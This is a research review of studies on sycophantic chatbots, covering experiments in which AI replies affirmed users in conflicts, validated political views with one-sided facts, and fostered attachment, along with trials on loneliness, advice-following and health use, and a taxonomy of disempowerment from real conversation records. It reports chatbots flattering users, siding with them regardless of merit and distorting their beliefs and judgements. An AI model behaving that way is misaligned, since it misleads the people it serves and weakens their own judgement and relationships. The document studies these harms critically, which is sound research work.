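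In a letter to Science in July 2026, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University accepts that the experiments establish cause and effect but questions the human judgments used as a baseline. Simanaitis (2026), in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*, quotes Meng's remark that "Humans are also likely to behave sycophantically", along with a warning that less agreeable systems might seem less empathetic and be harder to use. Cheng and colleagues replied under the same title that no single baseline can be right, because people use the same chatbot as an adviser, an editor and a neutral outsider. They had chosen judges with no stake in the quarrel because many users expect a chatbot to be that kind of judge. They found similar results with paid online workers in place of Reddit readers, but left open whether friends and relatives would differ from chatbots more or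 less than strangers do.

Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) made a fairer comparison in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, which appeared that November. Some participants discussed a decision about money with ChatGPT-5.5 and others with another participant, and both kinds of adviser received similar instructions. Using the grading method of Cheng and colleagues, Maier and colleagues found that 87 per cent of the AI advisers affirmed the person's plan, compared with 47 per cent of the human ones. Open challenges were rare, at 0 per cent for the AI advisers and 3 per cent for the human ones. The human advisers, who were strangers in a live chat, were much less critical than the Reddit commenters, though the subject was also less provocative. Meng was right that the choice of humans matters, but the gap between AI and people remained large. Its exact size is uncertain,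 because Maier and colleagues counted implicit as well as open approval, and human graders in the earlier work often disagreed about whether a reply was implicitly approving or neutral.

Newer models also tend to side with the user, at least on some decisions. Cheng and colleagues ran their tests between March and August 2025, so their percentages are a poor guide to any current product. But Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their own experiment to 102 other models, including leading ones from September 2026. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, and there was no significant trend in either direction after 2024. Those messages were about decisions such as how to invest or how much to share, so the results don't show how newer models judge family quarrels.

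### What a verdict does to the person judged

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined they had written a Reddit post and read one reply to it. One post came from a man who had announced his wife's pregnancy to his parents at his brother's house, three weeks after the brother's wife had a miscarriage. Reddit readers had blamed the writer of each post used, but GPT-4o had not. Half the participants read a reply that said they were not to blame, and the other half read one that agreed with the Reddit readers.

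In the other experiment, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own, such as leaving a sibling out of a party, and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers instructed one version of the chatbot to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified, and the other to treat them as unreasonable and unjustified. Afterwards, participants rated how right they had been, from 1 to 7, and how much they agreed that they should apologise, do something to improve the situation or change something about themselves.

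| Experiment | People | Belief in being right, approving compared with disapproving reply | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, tone varied | 804 | 2.04 points higher (62 per cent) | 1.45 points lower (28 per cent) |
| Imagined conflict, source label varied | 801 | 1.53 points higher (43 per cent) | 1.03 points lower (21 per cent) |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | 1.04 points higher (25 per cent) | 0.49 points lower (10 per cent) |

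The effects were smaller when people discussed their own conflicts, as one would expect, since they remembered what had happened and had probably made up their minds long before. A change of a whole point on a seven-point scale after one conversation is still considerable.

Participants in the imagined conflicts also wrote a message to the other person. Of those who had read a disapproving reply, 75 per cent apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had read an approving one. Writing a message is closer to behaviour than giving a rating, though nobody received the messages. In the live chats the researchers measured only intentions, straight after the conversation, so how many people later apologised is unknown.

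Part of the effect may come from the approving chatbot leaving out the other person's side. It mentioned that person less often and considered their point of view in fewer than a tenth of its replies. The man who described a quarrel with his wife would have heard a lot about his own patience and almost nothing about why she was upset. This finding comes from an exploratory analysis, and the researchers did not test whether adding the other person's view would have changed anyone's mind.

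### The missing neutral reply

These experiments compare approval with condemnation. Researchers instructed the comparison chatbot to see the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", but to say so politely. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* says the comparison models "gave it to them straight". That description is too favorable, because the chatbot had to find fault whatever the user told it.

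The percentages in the live chats imply that people rated how right they were at about 5.2 on average with the approving chatbot and 4.2 with the disapproving one. Participants gave no rating before the chat, and no comparison group talked to a neutral chatbot or skipped the chat. The approving chatbot may therefore have raised people's opinion of their conduct by a point, the disapproving one may have lowered it by a point, or both may have shifted it by less. Conlon and Schwardmann similarly object that the design doesn't identify the effect of talking to an AI compared with deciding without one. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge the gap and explain that people often took "neutral" replies as approval, which suggests that a chatbot can encourage a user simply by helping without comment.

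It is also unclear who was misled in the live chats. The researchers chose everyday conflicts in which either side could have a reasonable case, and no outsider judged who was at fault. Some people who became more willing to apologise after talking to the disapproving chatbot may not have owed anyone an apology. The experiment is therefore evidence that an AI's verdict can move people's view of their own conduct in whichever direction the developer chooses, but weaker evidence that flattery leaves them further from the truth. The imagined conflicts provide better evidence of that, since Reddit readers had at least agreed that the writers were wrong.

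Neither chatbot could suggest an apology, or any other step, unless the user asked about it. An ordinary chatbot might well have offered to draft a message to the sibling, even after saying the user had done nothing wrong. But the approving version endorsed users' actions at a realistic rate. Standard GPT-4o and GPT-5 did so about as often when the researchers gave them the same conversations.

### Tone, labels and the appearance of objectivity

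Cheng and colleagues tested whether a warm manner was responsible for the effect by rewriting the replies in different styles. A friendly version of the verdict on the pregnancy announcement began "Hey there", while a plainer version gave the same verdict for the same reasons. Style had no significant effect on how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends, which suggests that developers could not fix the problem by making chatbots sound more like machines.

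The friendly style probably made no clear difference because both versions told people they had done nothing wrong and gave them an excuse, that wanting to share happy news is natural. A person can use that excuse whether or not it comes with a cheerful greeting. The result does not conflict with the finding that training a model to be warm makes it less accurate, because that training changed what the model said, whereas here the researchers kept the content the same. The result also doesn't rule out an effect of style. According to the preprint, the friendly style could have weakened or strengthened the effect on people's belief that they were right by up to about half a point, out of an effect of about two points.

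In another experiment, an AI wrote every reply, but the researchers told participants that theirs came from either a person or an AI. People trusted the supposed human more, rated the reply as better and were more inclined to ask again. Yet the label made no significant difference to how far the reply changed their view of the conflict. The excuse may again explain this, since an argument can persuade someone who has a low opinion of its source. The Decoder reported that attempts to counteract the effect "failed entirely". That is fair for these two attempts, but an "AI" label is a weak countermeasure because readers don't learn from it that the source tends to take their side.

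In the experiment with labels, approval made participants surer that they were right and less willing to repair the conflict, and these effects were stronger among those who considered the adviser more objective. This fits Goldman's test, by which agreement is worth nothing if the adviser would have agreed anyway. People expect an impartial judge to pass this test and a loyal friend to fail it. A chatbot that sides with nearly everyone also fails, but a user who believes it is impartial will give its approval as much weight as a judge's.

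However, the researchers measured perceived objectivity instead of assigning it at random, so the influence could run the other way. People who are already convinced they are right tend to see an adviser who agrees with them as fair. In the live chats, 7 per cent of people who talked to the approving chatbot and 8 per cent of those who talked to the disapproving one described it as objective or unbiased without being asked. Cheng and colleagues write that participants "frequently" used such words about flattering models. That is a strong word for 7 per cent, though a direct question would probably have produced a higher figure. The similar percentages suggest that people can't tell the two chatbots apart by how neutral they seem.

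### One-sided facts and praise

Experiments on political opinions come closer to including the neutral group that was missing. Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 3,285 people for *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*. They measured extremity (how far an opinion lies towards one end of the scale) separately from certainty, because someone can be completely sure of a moderate view.

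In the first experiment described in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”* (Hedrih, 2026), 1,083 Americans talked to GPT-4o, most of them about gun control. One group used the ordinary model, one used a version instructed to validate their view, and one used a version instructed to question it. A control group talked about owning dogs and cats. Participants rated their opinion and their certainty before and after the chat. The second experiment used GPT-5 and added abortion, immigration and universal healthcare as topics.

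Brief chats with the validating chatbots made opinions more extreme and more certain, and chats with the questioning ones made them less so. Both kinds of chatbot were instructed to take a side. Conlon and Schwardmann note that the ordinary models had no effect on political attitudes, which limits what the experiments imply for everyday use.

The third experiment, with 1,183 people and models from three companies, tested the effects of facts and validation separately. Some of the agreeable chatbots gave facts that supported the participant's opinion, while others validated the opinion without facts. The researchers divided the disagreeable chatbots in the same way. Rathje and colleagues found that the one-sided facts mainly drove how extreme and certain people's views became, while validation drove how much they enjoyed the chat.

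Removing a chatbot's compliments without changing how it selects facts would therefore make it less pleasant but do little about the change in opinions. This agrees with the simulations in which a chatbot misled users by choosing among true facts. Likewise, in Conlon and Schwardmann's data on decisions, the share of arguments that supported a participant's leaning was the best predictor of how the chat affected the decision, and flattery was the weakest. Quarrels may work in a similar way. A chatbot has no independent facts about a family Christmas, but it can choose which considerations to raise, and the approving chatbot mostly raised the user's own.

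Participants who had talked to a validating chatbot were also more likely to rate themselves as better than average on desirable traits such as intelligence and empathy. People tend to do this anyway, so the chatbots added to an existing bias. They had this effect even though the conversations were about political topics such as gun control or healthcare. Being told that one's view is thoughtful could have this effect, and so could seeing many facts that appear to support it.

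### Noticing flattery and liking it

In all three experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people preferred the approving replies, rating them higher in quality and trusting them more. In the live chats, their stated likelihood of returning to the chatbot with a similar question was also about 13 per cent higher. Participants in the research by Rathje and colleagues also preferred the agreeable chatbots and chose to talk to them.

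Both findings depend on what the agreeable answers were compared with. People preferred approval to criticism, but that doesn't mean they want as much approval as possible. When Conlon and Schwardmann made their chatbot more flattering, users found it slightly less useful and slightly less enjoyable. If this holds in the market, competition for users would keep chatbots about as agreeable as they are now, rather than making them steadily more so.

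People can recognise flattery when it is strong. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants rated highly sycophantic chatbots as more sycophantic than restrained ones by 2.32 standard deviations, a very large difference for a psychological experiment. The gap was largest for uncritical agreement and much smaller for excitement, so an excited manner was a relatively poor sign of sycophancy.

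People do not seem to become suspicious when they notice that an adviser agrees with them. Rathje and colleagues found that people considered agreeable chatbots unbiased and disagreeable ones highly biased. In Maier and colleagues' study of live advice, participants judged the AI's advice to be closer to their own opinion and more reassuring than the human advice, yet they also rated the AI as more trustworthy. The more an adviser, human or AI, agreed with participants, the less manipulative they thought it was. This mistake is easy to make during a conversation, because an adviser who shares one's view appears simply to have seen the facts correctly.

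Suspicion gave limited protection in any case. People called the disagreeable chatbots biased, but talking to them still made opinions less certain.

### Praise, criticism and self-esteem

People can rate themselves cleverer than average and still feel worthless, so higher self-ratings don't necessarily mean higher self-esteem. There is little direct evidence on how a chatbot's verdict affects self-esteem, and some of the most relevant experiments predate today's chatbots.

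In *Silicon Sycophants* (1997), B. J. Fogg and Clifford Nass had 41 people work on a task with a computer that gave them feedback. They told some participants that the computer's praise had nothing to do with how well they were doing. These participants still felt better and thought more highly of their own performance than people who got neutral feedback did, and they responded much like those who believed the praise was sincere. The study was small and used a primitive program, but it tested whether praise affects people who know it carries no information, which is the question most relevant to the man who asked a chatbot whether he was a failure.

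Rejection by a machine can also lower self-esteem. In *How Low Can You Go?* (2004), Lisa Zadro, Kipling Williams and Rick Richardson had people play a computer ball-tossing game in which the other players stopped throwing them the ball. Self-esteem fell about as much when participants believed the other players were computer programs as when they believed the players were human. This is hard to reconcile with Leary's finding that exclusion by a random draw did not affect self-esteem. Perhaps people react to being left out before they consider who is excluding them. The drop was measured right after a short game, so it does not show a lasting change in self-worth.

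People may be able to defend themselves when a decision concerns something more important. In *Thumbs Up or Down* (2022), Gizem Yalcin and colleagues studied how people reacted to decisions about their own applications. Acceptance pleased people less when it came from an algorithm than from a person, but the source mattered less for rejections. The researchers argue that people find it harder to take credit for an algorithm's approval, but easy to explain away a rejection from either source. If chatbots worked the same way, their praise and criticism would both have less effect than one might fear. But those algorithms only announced a decision, whereas a chatbot gives reasons, refers to details of the user's life and replies when the user objects.

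The disapproving chatbot in the live chats provides the most direct evidence here on harsh verdicts from a modern system. People who talked to it thought less well of their conduct than people who talked to the approving one, but without a neutral group, it is impossible to tell how much of the gap the disapproving chatbot caused. It politely criticised one action in a conflict that the researchers had chosen to be mild. Telling a teenager that her face is a four out of ten, or a novelist that he has no talent, is a different kind of judgement, and its effect can't safely be estimated from these results. The people most likely to ask for such judgements may also differ from the general adult samples in these experiments, since someone who already feels worthless might dismiss a compliment but believe an insult.

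### More trust, but no change in donations

Maier and colleagues tested whether a preference for AI advice changes what people do with real money. They entered participants in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize each would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some with nobody. The final sample of 572 included the people who acted as advisers.

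Participants rated the AI as more rational, more trustworthy and more convincing than the human advisers, each by around 0.9 standard deviations or more. Much of this may reflect effort, since the AI wrote 525 words per conversation on average and the human advisers, who were strangers, wrote about 65. This difference also explains why the result seems to conflict with the experiment in which people trusted a reply more if they thought a human had written it. That experiment changed only the label on identical text, while here the AI also gave much fuller answers. More than a third of the people with a human adviser did not believe they had talked to a human, but leaving them out made little difference to the results.

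Donations averaged £25.80 after AI advice, £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 with no advice, and the differences were not statistically significant. This is fairly weak evidence that AI advice has no effect, because the results were only about 2.4 times as likely if AI advice and no advice lead to equal donations as if they do not. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that average donations after AI advice could be anywhere from about £10 lower to £1 higher than with no advice. Unlike the other two groups, the group without advice never stated a preference before deciding, so comparisons with it are somewhat less reliable than the comparison between AI and human advice.

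The result is compatible with the findings of Cheng and colleagues because the two studies measured different things. An approving chatbot can change how someone interprets a quarrel without changing how much of a £97 prize they want to keep. Participants in the donation study had also usually settled on an amount before the chat, and that amount strongly predicted the final one. The study did not measure whether people felt better about keeping the money after an AI had agreed with them, which would have been closer to the harm described in the other experiments.

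The chatbot's suggestions are another possible explanation. When Maier and colleagues asked the model to make the decision itself, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 trials. In conversation it suggested £36.70 on average, almost exactly what the human advisers suggested, because it had adapted to what the user seemed willing to give. If it had recommended the full £97, people might have given more, or they might have ignored the advice.

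## Trials and surveys on reliance and the loss of human support

Most of the experiments on flattery questioned people within minutes of a single conversation, too soon to find out whether they had stopped asking anyone else. Displacement of a person's own judgement or of other people's help builds up over weeks, and it is easy to assume where it hasn't happened. A man who asks a chatbot about a rash at three in the morning hasn't replaced anyone's help if he would otherwise have lain awake worrying. If he would have rung his sister after breakfast, he has lost that call and whatever else they would have talked about. But a chatbot might also help him finish work early and see her more often.

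To tell whether a chatbot displaces human support, researchers need to know what the same people would have done without it. Random assignment lets them estimate this on average, because apart from access to AI, the groups differ only by chance. The comparison group has to use no AI, or much less of it, since a trial of two chatbots can only show which has better effects. Researchers also have to measure whatever the chatbot might displace, such as time with friends, because people can stay cheerful even as they lose touch with their friends.

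### Two weeks without AI

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, met most of these conditions. They paid 625 Americans who spent at least 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT to give up AI assistants for either one day or 14 days. A browser extension blocked 36 AI sites and checked each person's ChatGPT account for messages sent from other devices.

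Compared with the one-day group, people who gave up AI for two weeks became less lonely by 0.10 standard deviations. That would move someone of average loneliness from the 50th percentile to the 46th. The two-week group also saw people in person more often (by 0.18 standard deviations) and felt better supported (by 0.10). Their mood, general well-being and working hours did not change significantly.

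About 84 per cent of these people used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, and only 3 per cent of the collected conversations dealt with relationships or personal reflection. If AI reduced their contact with other people, it did so mostly by replacing conversations about practical matters such as recipes and work problems. In written answers, 7.7 per cent of the two-week group said they had turned to other people for things they would have got from an AI, while 42 per cent noticed little or no change in their social lives.

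The result is less certain than the trial's design would suggest. Participants knew how long they were giving up AI, and those who expected two weeks without it to be sociable may have reported that it was. Some attributed the benefits to having more free time or spending less time on their devices, and giving up computer games might have had the same effect. The researchers had planned the trial to detect effects about three times as large as the one they found on loneliness, which only just reached statistical significance. Drop-out was also uneven, at 26 per cent in the one-day group and 14 per cent in the two-week group, perhaps because the two-week group could earn $80 for staying off AI and the one-day group less than $6. An analysis that adjusted for drop-out gave similar results.

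Two weeks after the trial, the gap in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations among the 442 people who replied, yet ChatGPT records shared by some of them showed no significant difference in use between the groups. New habits of calling friends or a change in how people described themselves could explain why the gap remained. If chatting simply took up hours people would have spent with others, the benefit should have been greater for those who used AI more each day. It was no greater for them, although it was greater for people who had held their accounts longer. The trial is still the best evidence so far that everyday AI use displaces some human contact, and it suggests that the average effect is small.

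### Why lonely people's heavier use proves little

MIT and OpenAI's four-week trial could not test displacement in this way, because every participant used a chatbot. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, randomly assigned people to use text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their own choice. They asked everyone to talk to GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day. Of the 2,539 people who enrolled, 981 completed the study, so the results describe people willing to keep up a daily chat for a month.

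The assigned format and topics made little difference. After the researchers adjusted for time spent chatting, people with either voice ended 0.03 to 0.04 points less lonely than those with text, on a scale from 1 to 4. People given personal topics ended 0.03 points lonelier than those who chose their own, but 0.06 points less emotionally dependent on the chatbot, on a scale from 1 to 5. Even these comparisons are not purely random, because the voices led people to chat for longer, and adjusting for something the assignment changed can distort the result. Across all the groups, loneliness and time with other people both fell slightly over the month, which could be just a seasonal change.

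Participants decided how long to chat beyond the five minutes. Those who spent more time each day ended the month lonelier, more dependent on the chatbot and less sociable, even after Fang and colleagues allowed for how lonely and sociable they were at the start. People also chat for longer because they are lonely, so this result does not establish that long chats make people lonely.

Consider an invented example in which 20 of 100 participants lose a close friend in the second week. The loss would raise their loneliness by 0.5 points, but they start chatting twice as long as everyone else, which limits the rise to 0.4. Nothing changes for the other 80. At the end of the month, the heavy users are 0.4 points lonelier than the light users, even though the chatbot has helped every one of them. Adjusting for loneliness at the start doesn't remove this difference, because the friends left after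 the first survey. Long chats may also do real harm, but heavy use would correlate with loneliness in either case.

*Living with AI Companions* (2026) has a similar weakness. It twice surveyed users of AI companions, which are chatbots designed to act as friends or partners. Those who used their companions more intensively spent less time with people in person and had lower well-being. The estimated effect of earlier use on well-being through lost human contact was tiny (−0.02). Later use and time with people were both measured in the second survey, so the study can't establish which changed first. For example, someone whose friends have moved away may talk to a companion more because they see less of people.

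### A month of friendly conversation

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with far less drop-out. The researchers, from Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to discuss either emotional matters or politics with a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and 89 per cent finished. They also adjusted the model's internal activity directly to set its manner anywhere from cold and formal to eager for friendship.

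The friendly versions were rated 11 points out of 100 more engaging at first, but only 4 points more by the twentieth session. Attachment did not fade in the same way. People who talked to the friendly versions were about 6 points sadder when conversations ended, and by the end of the month they were about 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship. Moderately friendly versions had the strongest effects, and the typical model released in 2025 was not much less friendly than those.

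This friendliness did not measurably improve people's health. Its estimated effect was 0.00 standard deviations on emotional health and 0.04 on a combined measure of loneliness and social connection, which was not significant. Discussing emotional matters for a month left people's emotional health 0.06 standard deviations lower than discussing politics did. But the people who discussed emotional matters were no worse off than people in a parallel study who had talked to the chatbot only once, while those who discussed politics were slightly better off. The researchers did not randomise people between the two studies, so this is weak evidence that emotional conversations failed to help people rather than harmed them.

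Kirk and colleagues classed 23 per cent of participants as showing signals of "dependency formation", and estimated that friendly versions added one such person for every 23 users. The label means only that a person's sadness at parting rose over the month while their enjoyment fell, and is not a clinical diagnosis. Participants used the chatbot for ten minutes a day, so the study is weak evidence about people who talk to one for hours. Dependence in those people is more likely to show up in records of real conversations.

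Companion chatbots may be less habit-forming than their reputation suggests. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a 21-day trial in which 183 people either chatted daily with an AI companion or played word games. It reports no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, and that the word games had proved more habit-forming four weeks later.

### When friends seem harder work

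A chatbot could also damage friendships without reducing the time people spend with friends. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 1,364 Americans who either had no assigned AI or discussed personal dilemmas with GPT-4o in 12 sessions over three weeks. One version of the chatbot agreed with users, one stayed neutral and one challenged them. About 84 per cent of the people with a chatbot completed every session, and 90 per cent of those without one completed both surveys.

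People with the agreeable chatbot spent as much time with others as people with the neutral one, but were slightly less satisfied with their social interactions (5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70). They were also nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to the chatbot as to close friends and family. In a separate experiment with 592 people, a single agreeable conversation led participants to expect that a friend, relative or partner would take more effort to understand them (by 0.18 standard deviations). A relative who asks questions may well seem hard work after a chatbot that has already taken one's side.

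The trial cannot show whether the agreeable chatbot lowered people's satisfaction or the neutral one raised it, because the researchers asked about satisfaction during the three weeks but surveyed the group without AI only at the beginning and end. They also chose topics in which the user was considering something unwise, so that flattery would matter. This probably made the difference between the chatbots larger than it would be in everyday use.

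Cheng and colleagues compared approving replies with critical ones, but not with neutral ones. In a further experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues with 1,099 people, one conversation with an agreeable chatbot made participants no more likely to blame the other person in a conflict than a neutral conversation did. Some of the effect that Cheng and colleagues attributed to flattery may therefore have come from the critical replies, although blaming someone else is not quite the same as believing oneself to be right. Three weeks of agreement also did not make people more likely to rate themselves above average, whereas the short political chats that Rathje and colleagues studied did.

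### Following an AI's advice

People often act on what chatbots tell them. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, had 2,302 British adults talk with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a comparison group discussed hobbies. About 95 per cent of the participants answered follow-up questions two to three weeks later.

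By then, 75.6 per cent of the people who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice. Giving the chatbot personal details about the user raised that figure from 73.6 to 77.7 per cent. Even among people who called their problem very severe, it was 62 per cent. Among those who had talked about hobbies, 59.5 per cent said they had followed the advice, which suggests that much of the advice was easy to take.

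Luettgau and colleagues found no clear link between how much was at stake and whether people followed the advice, and they worry that users don't adjust their reliance to the risk. But apparently only seven people received advice in the highest-stakes category, so the trial provides little evidence about decisions like leaving a marriage or stopping a medicine. The figures are also self-reported, and someone who was going to see a dentist anyway might count the visit as following advice.

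People can follow advice without over-trusting it. Fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the chatbot's messages were potentially harmful, and a filter removed those before anyone read them. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment in which people seldom adopted an AI's moral advice when its reasons were bad, and takes this as a sign that people don't follow AI blindly. The experiment is less reassuring about a fluent chatbot, which can usually produce a plausible reason for whatever it recommends.

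The advice did not make people feel better than a chat about hobbies did. Straight after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem were 0.09 standard deviations lower in well-being than the hobby group, perhaps because thinking about problems is unpleasant. By the second survey, the difference was 0.02 and not significant. People who had followed advice felt better than those who hadn't, but this was equally true of people who had followed tips about their hobbies, so the difference may only reflect the kind of person who follows tips. Symptoms of depression or anxiety worsened in 6 to 8 per cent of people, at similar rates in every group.

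Because all participants talked to an AI, the trial can't show whether the AI's advice was better than no advice or a friend's advice. It also did not test whether participants became less able to decide things for themselves, which is the part of displacement that researchers know least about.

### What chatbots do for people who need help

Chatbots built for therapy have had better results than general ones, at least in some early trials. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (2025), Michael Heinz, Nicholas Jacobson and colleagues at Dartmouth tested Therabot, which they had trained on therapeutic conversations written with experts. They gave it to about half of 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or an eating disorder, and put the rest on a waiting list. After four weeks, the Therabot users' symptoms had improved more, by roughly 0.6 to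 0.9 standard deviations depending on the condition. These effects are large, and far exceed any in the trials of general chatbots.

A waiting list is a weak comparison, however, because people on it get no attention and know they are missing out. The researchers also monitored Therabot's messages, which few companies could afford to do for every user of a commercial product. Luettgau and colleagues say there is still no consensus on how well such chatbots work in the long term. Trials comparing them with a human therapist or a good self-help book would show whether they should replace other kinds of help or only be used where those are unavailable.

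Ordinary companion chatbots can relieve loneliness for a while. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), Julian De Freitas and colleagues found that talking to one reduced people's loneliness about as much as chatting with another person, and more than watching videos. This doesn't conflict with the trials that found no benefit after a month, because a conversation can relieve loneliness each time without making someone less lonely in general. Someone who is miserable still has good reason to want temporary relief.

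The average loss of human contact that Zhao and colleagues found may not apply to people who had hardly any contact to begin with, since they have less human help to lose. In a 2024 survey by Bethanie Maples and colleagues of 1,006 students who used the companion app Replika, 30 said without prompting that it had stopped them from attempting suicide. The survey had no comparison group, and some of the 30 might have avoided an attempt without Replika. It would still be unreasonable to dismiss their reports just because the average user gains nothing measurable.

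### Who asks, and whom they would have asked

Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 American adults in February and found that one in ten said they used chatbots for emotional support. Pew's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) reports that the share was one in five among adults under 30. According to The Next Web (2026), 4 per cent of adults in the February survey said they used chatbots for companionship.

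The figure was much higher among the British participants in the trial by Kirk and colleagues, 33 per cent of whom said they had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year. Only 8 per cent did so every week. This question covered more kinds of use, and people who sign up for a month of chatting with an AI may be unusually keen on it. Most of those who had used AI in this way used general chatbots such as ChatGPT, and only 5 per cent had used a product designed for companionship.

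In June 2026, 39 per cent of Americans said that chatbots do more to hurt than to help people who use them for loneliness, while 19 per cent said the opposite, according to Pew Research Center's *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness* (2026). Adults under 30 were the most worried, with 49 per cent saying chatbots do more to hurt, even though they are also the most likely to use chatbots for emotional support. They may know more people who use chatbots this way too much, or think that other people are more easily harmed than they are. Opinion was more evenly divided about stress, and roughly three in ten people were unsure about each problem.

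Surveys about health come closer to measuring whether AI replaces a person. A KFF poll reported in The Star's *Why many Americans are turning to AI for health advice* (2026) found that about eight in ten American adults had sought health information from a professional in the past year, and about three in ten from an AI tool. For most people, chatbots seem to add to medical care. *More Americans using AI for health advice but trust remains low* (2026) reports a similar finding from a Gallup survey. Among people who use AI for health, 59 per cent looked things up before seeing a doctor, and 56 per cent used AI afterwards to understand what they had heard.

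In the Gallup survey, 14 per cent of recent users had skipped a visit to the doctor after getting health information from an AI. This is displacement, but it isn't necessarily harmful, since some visits are unnecessary and the survey doesn't show which of the skipped visits were needed. Some users also turned to AI because they couldn't afford or find a doctor, and may otherwise have had no advice at all.

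People can find a chatbot useful without trusting it much. The Gallup survey found that trust in AI medical advice remained low. Yet *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports that nearly all people who use chatbots for health find the information helpful. Someone who half trusts an answer can use it to prepare better questions for a doctor. But people who find chatbots unhelpful presumably stop using them, so current users' satisfaction overstates how well chatbots serve everyone who tries them.

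### When the AI disagrees with the doctor

A patient who keeps seeing a doctor may still begin to judge the doctor by what an AI says. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Disagrees*, tested this with 135 American adults, each of whom had a short online session about stress with "Dr. Alex", a language model playing a doctor. Dr. Alex recommended cognitive behavioural therapy, a talking treatment that works on habits of thought, and offered a second opinion from an AI assistant called CareBot, which either agreed or disagreed.

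When CareBot disagreed with the doctor, participants saw the medical question as more uncertain and trusted the doctor less as a result. The effect on uncertainty was especially strong among people who believe machines are more accurate and objective than humans, according to Penn State's *AI disagreement may shake patient trust in doctors*. Those people come close to treating the AI as an authority over the doctor, although in this study both were computer programs that had not examined anyone.

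When the AI agreed with the doctor, participants found the recommendation more credible but the doctor lazier, perhaps because a doctor who consults an AI and gets the same answer seems to have avoided some work. Penn State's press release attributes the impression of laziness to disagreement instead, but the paper's abstract is the better guide to what the experiment found.

A real doctor might suffer less from CareBot's disagreement, because patients have usually met the doctor before and can see the doctor's face and framed degree. But the effect might be greater when the diagnosis is cancer rather than stress. The experiment was small, and its effects appeared only among participants who found Dr. Alex fairly human, so it gives little idea of how large the effect would be in a clinic.

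Doctors may lose some trust merely by using AI. In a survey experiment reported in *Impact of AI-Assisted Diagnosis on American Patients' Trust* (Chen and Cui, 2025), people trusted doctors who used AI to help with a diagnosis considerably less than doctors who didn't. A doctor who consults an AI to reassure a patient could therefore increase the patient's doubts, even if the AI agrees with the doctor.

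Patients are sometimes right to trust a doctor less. Doctors can be wrong, which is why people seek second opinions, and a well-founded disagreement is a good reason to become less certain. S. Shyam Sundar, one of the researchers behind the CareBot experiment, suggests that doctors explain why an AI's advice might differ from theirs, for example because its data come mostly from white Western patients and the patient is neither white nor Western. Having a reason to weigh is more useful to the patient than knowing only that the AI's advice differs.

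## What records of real conversations show

Trials are poor at finding rare harms. If a chatbot drew one user in a thousand into a delusion, a trial with 2,000 people would include about two such users, and they would barely change the average. Records of real conversations cover far more people, who chose their own topics and had no researcher watching. But a record contains only what the user and the chatbot wrote, so researchers have to infer what happened in the user's life.

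In the largest study of this kind, Sharma and colleagues analysed 1,499,397 consumer conversations with Claude that took place between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic, which holds the records.

### Three distortions and four amplifying factors

Sharma and colleagues divide disempowerment into distortions of a person's beliefs, value judgements and actions. In their example, someone is deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. A chatbot could distort this person's beliefs by describing the forest as scrubland when endangered species live there. It could distort their value judgement by nudging them to put the economy first when they care more about the forest. It could also distort their action if it drafts a public comment that misstates their position and they send it because they are short of time.

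The researchers could rarely tell from a transcript what someone truly valued, so they mostly rated the potential for each distortion. They also rated four "amplifying factors", which might make disempowerment more likely but are not disempowerment themselves. These are authority projection, attachment to the chatbot, dependency on it in daily life, and vulnerability caused by events such as a bereavement or a mental health crisis. Each rating was none, mild, moderate or severe.

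| Rating scale | Example of moderate | Example of severe |
|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | Telling a user that a neighbour could well be spying through the television | Confirming a government plot |
| Distorted value judgements | "tell me if I'm a good person" | "I only trust your ethical guidance" |
| Distorted actions | Repeatedly asking what to do about important decisions | Handing over decisions in most areas of life |
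| Authority projection | Repeatedly telling the chatbot that it is always right | Calling it "Master" and asking its permission |
| Attachment | "you understand me better than anyone" | "I don't know who I am without you" |
| Dependency | Distress when the chatbot is unavailable | Being unable to get through the day without it |
| Vulnerability | Acute distress or a major upheaval | An acute crisis or immediate danger |

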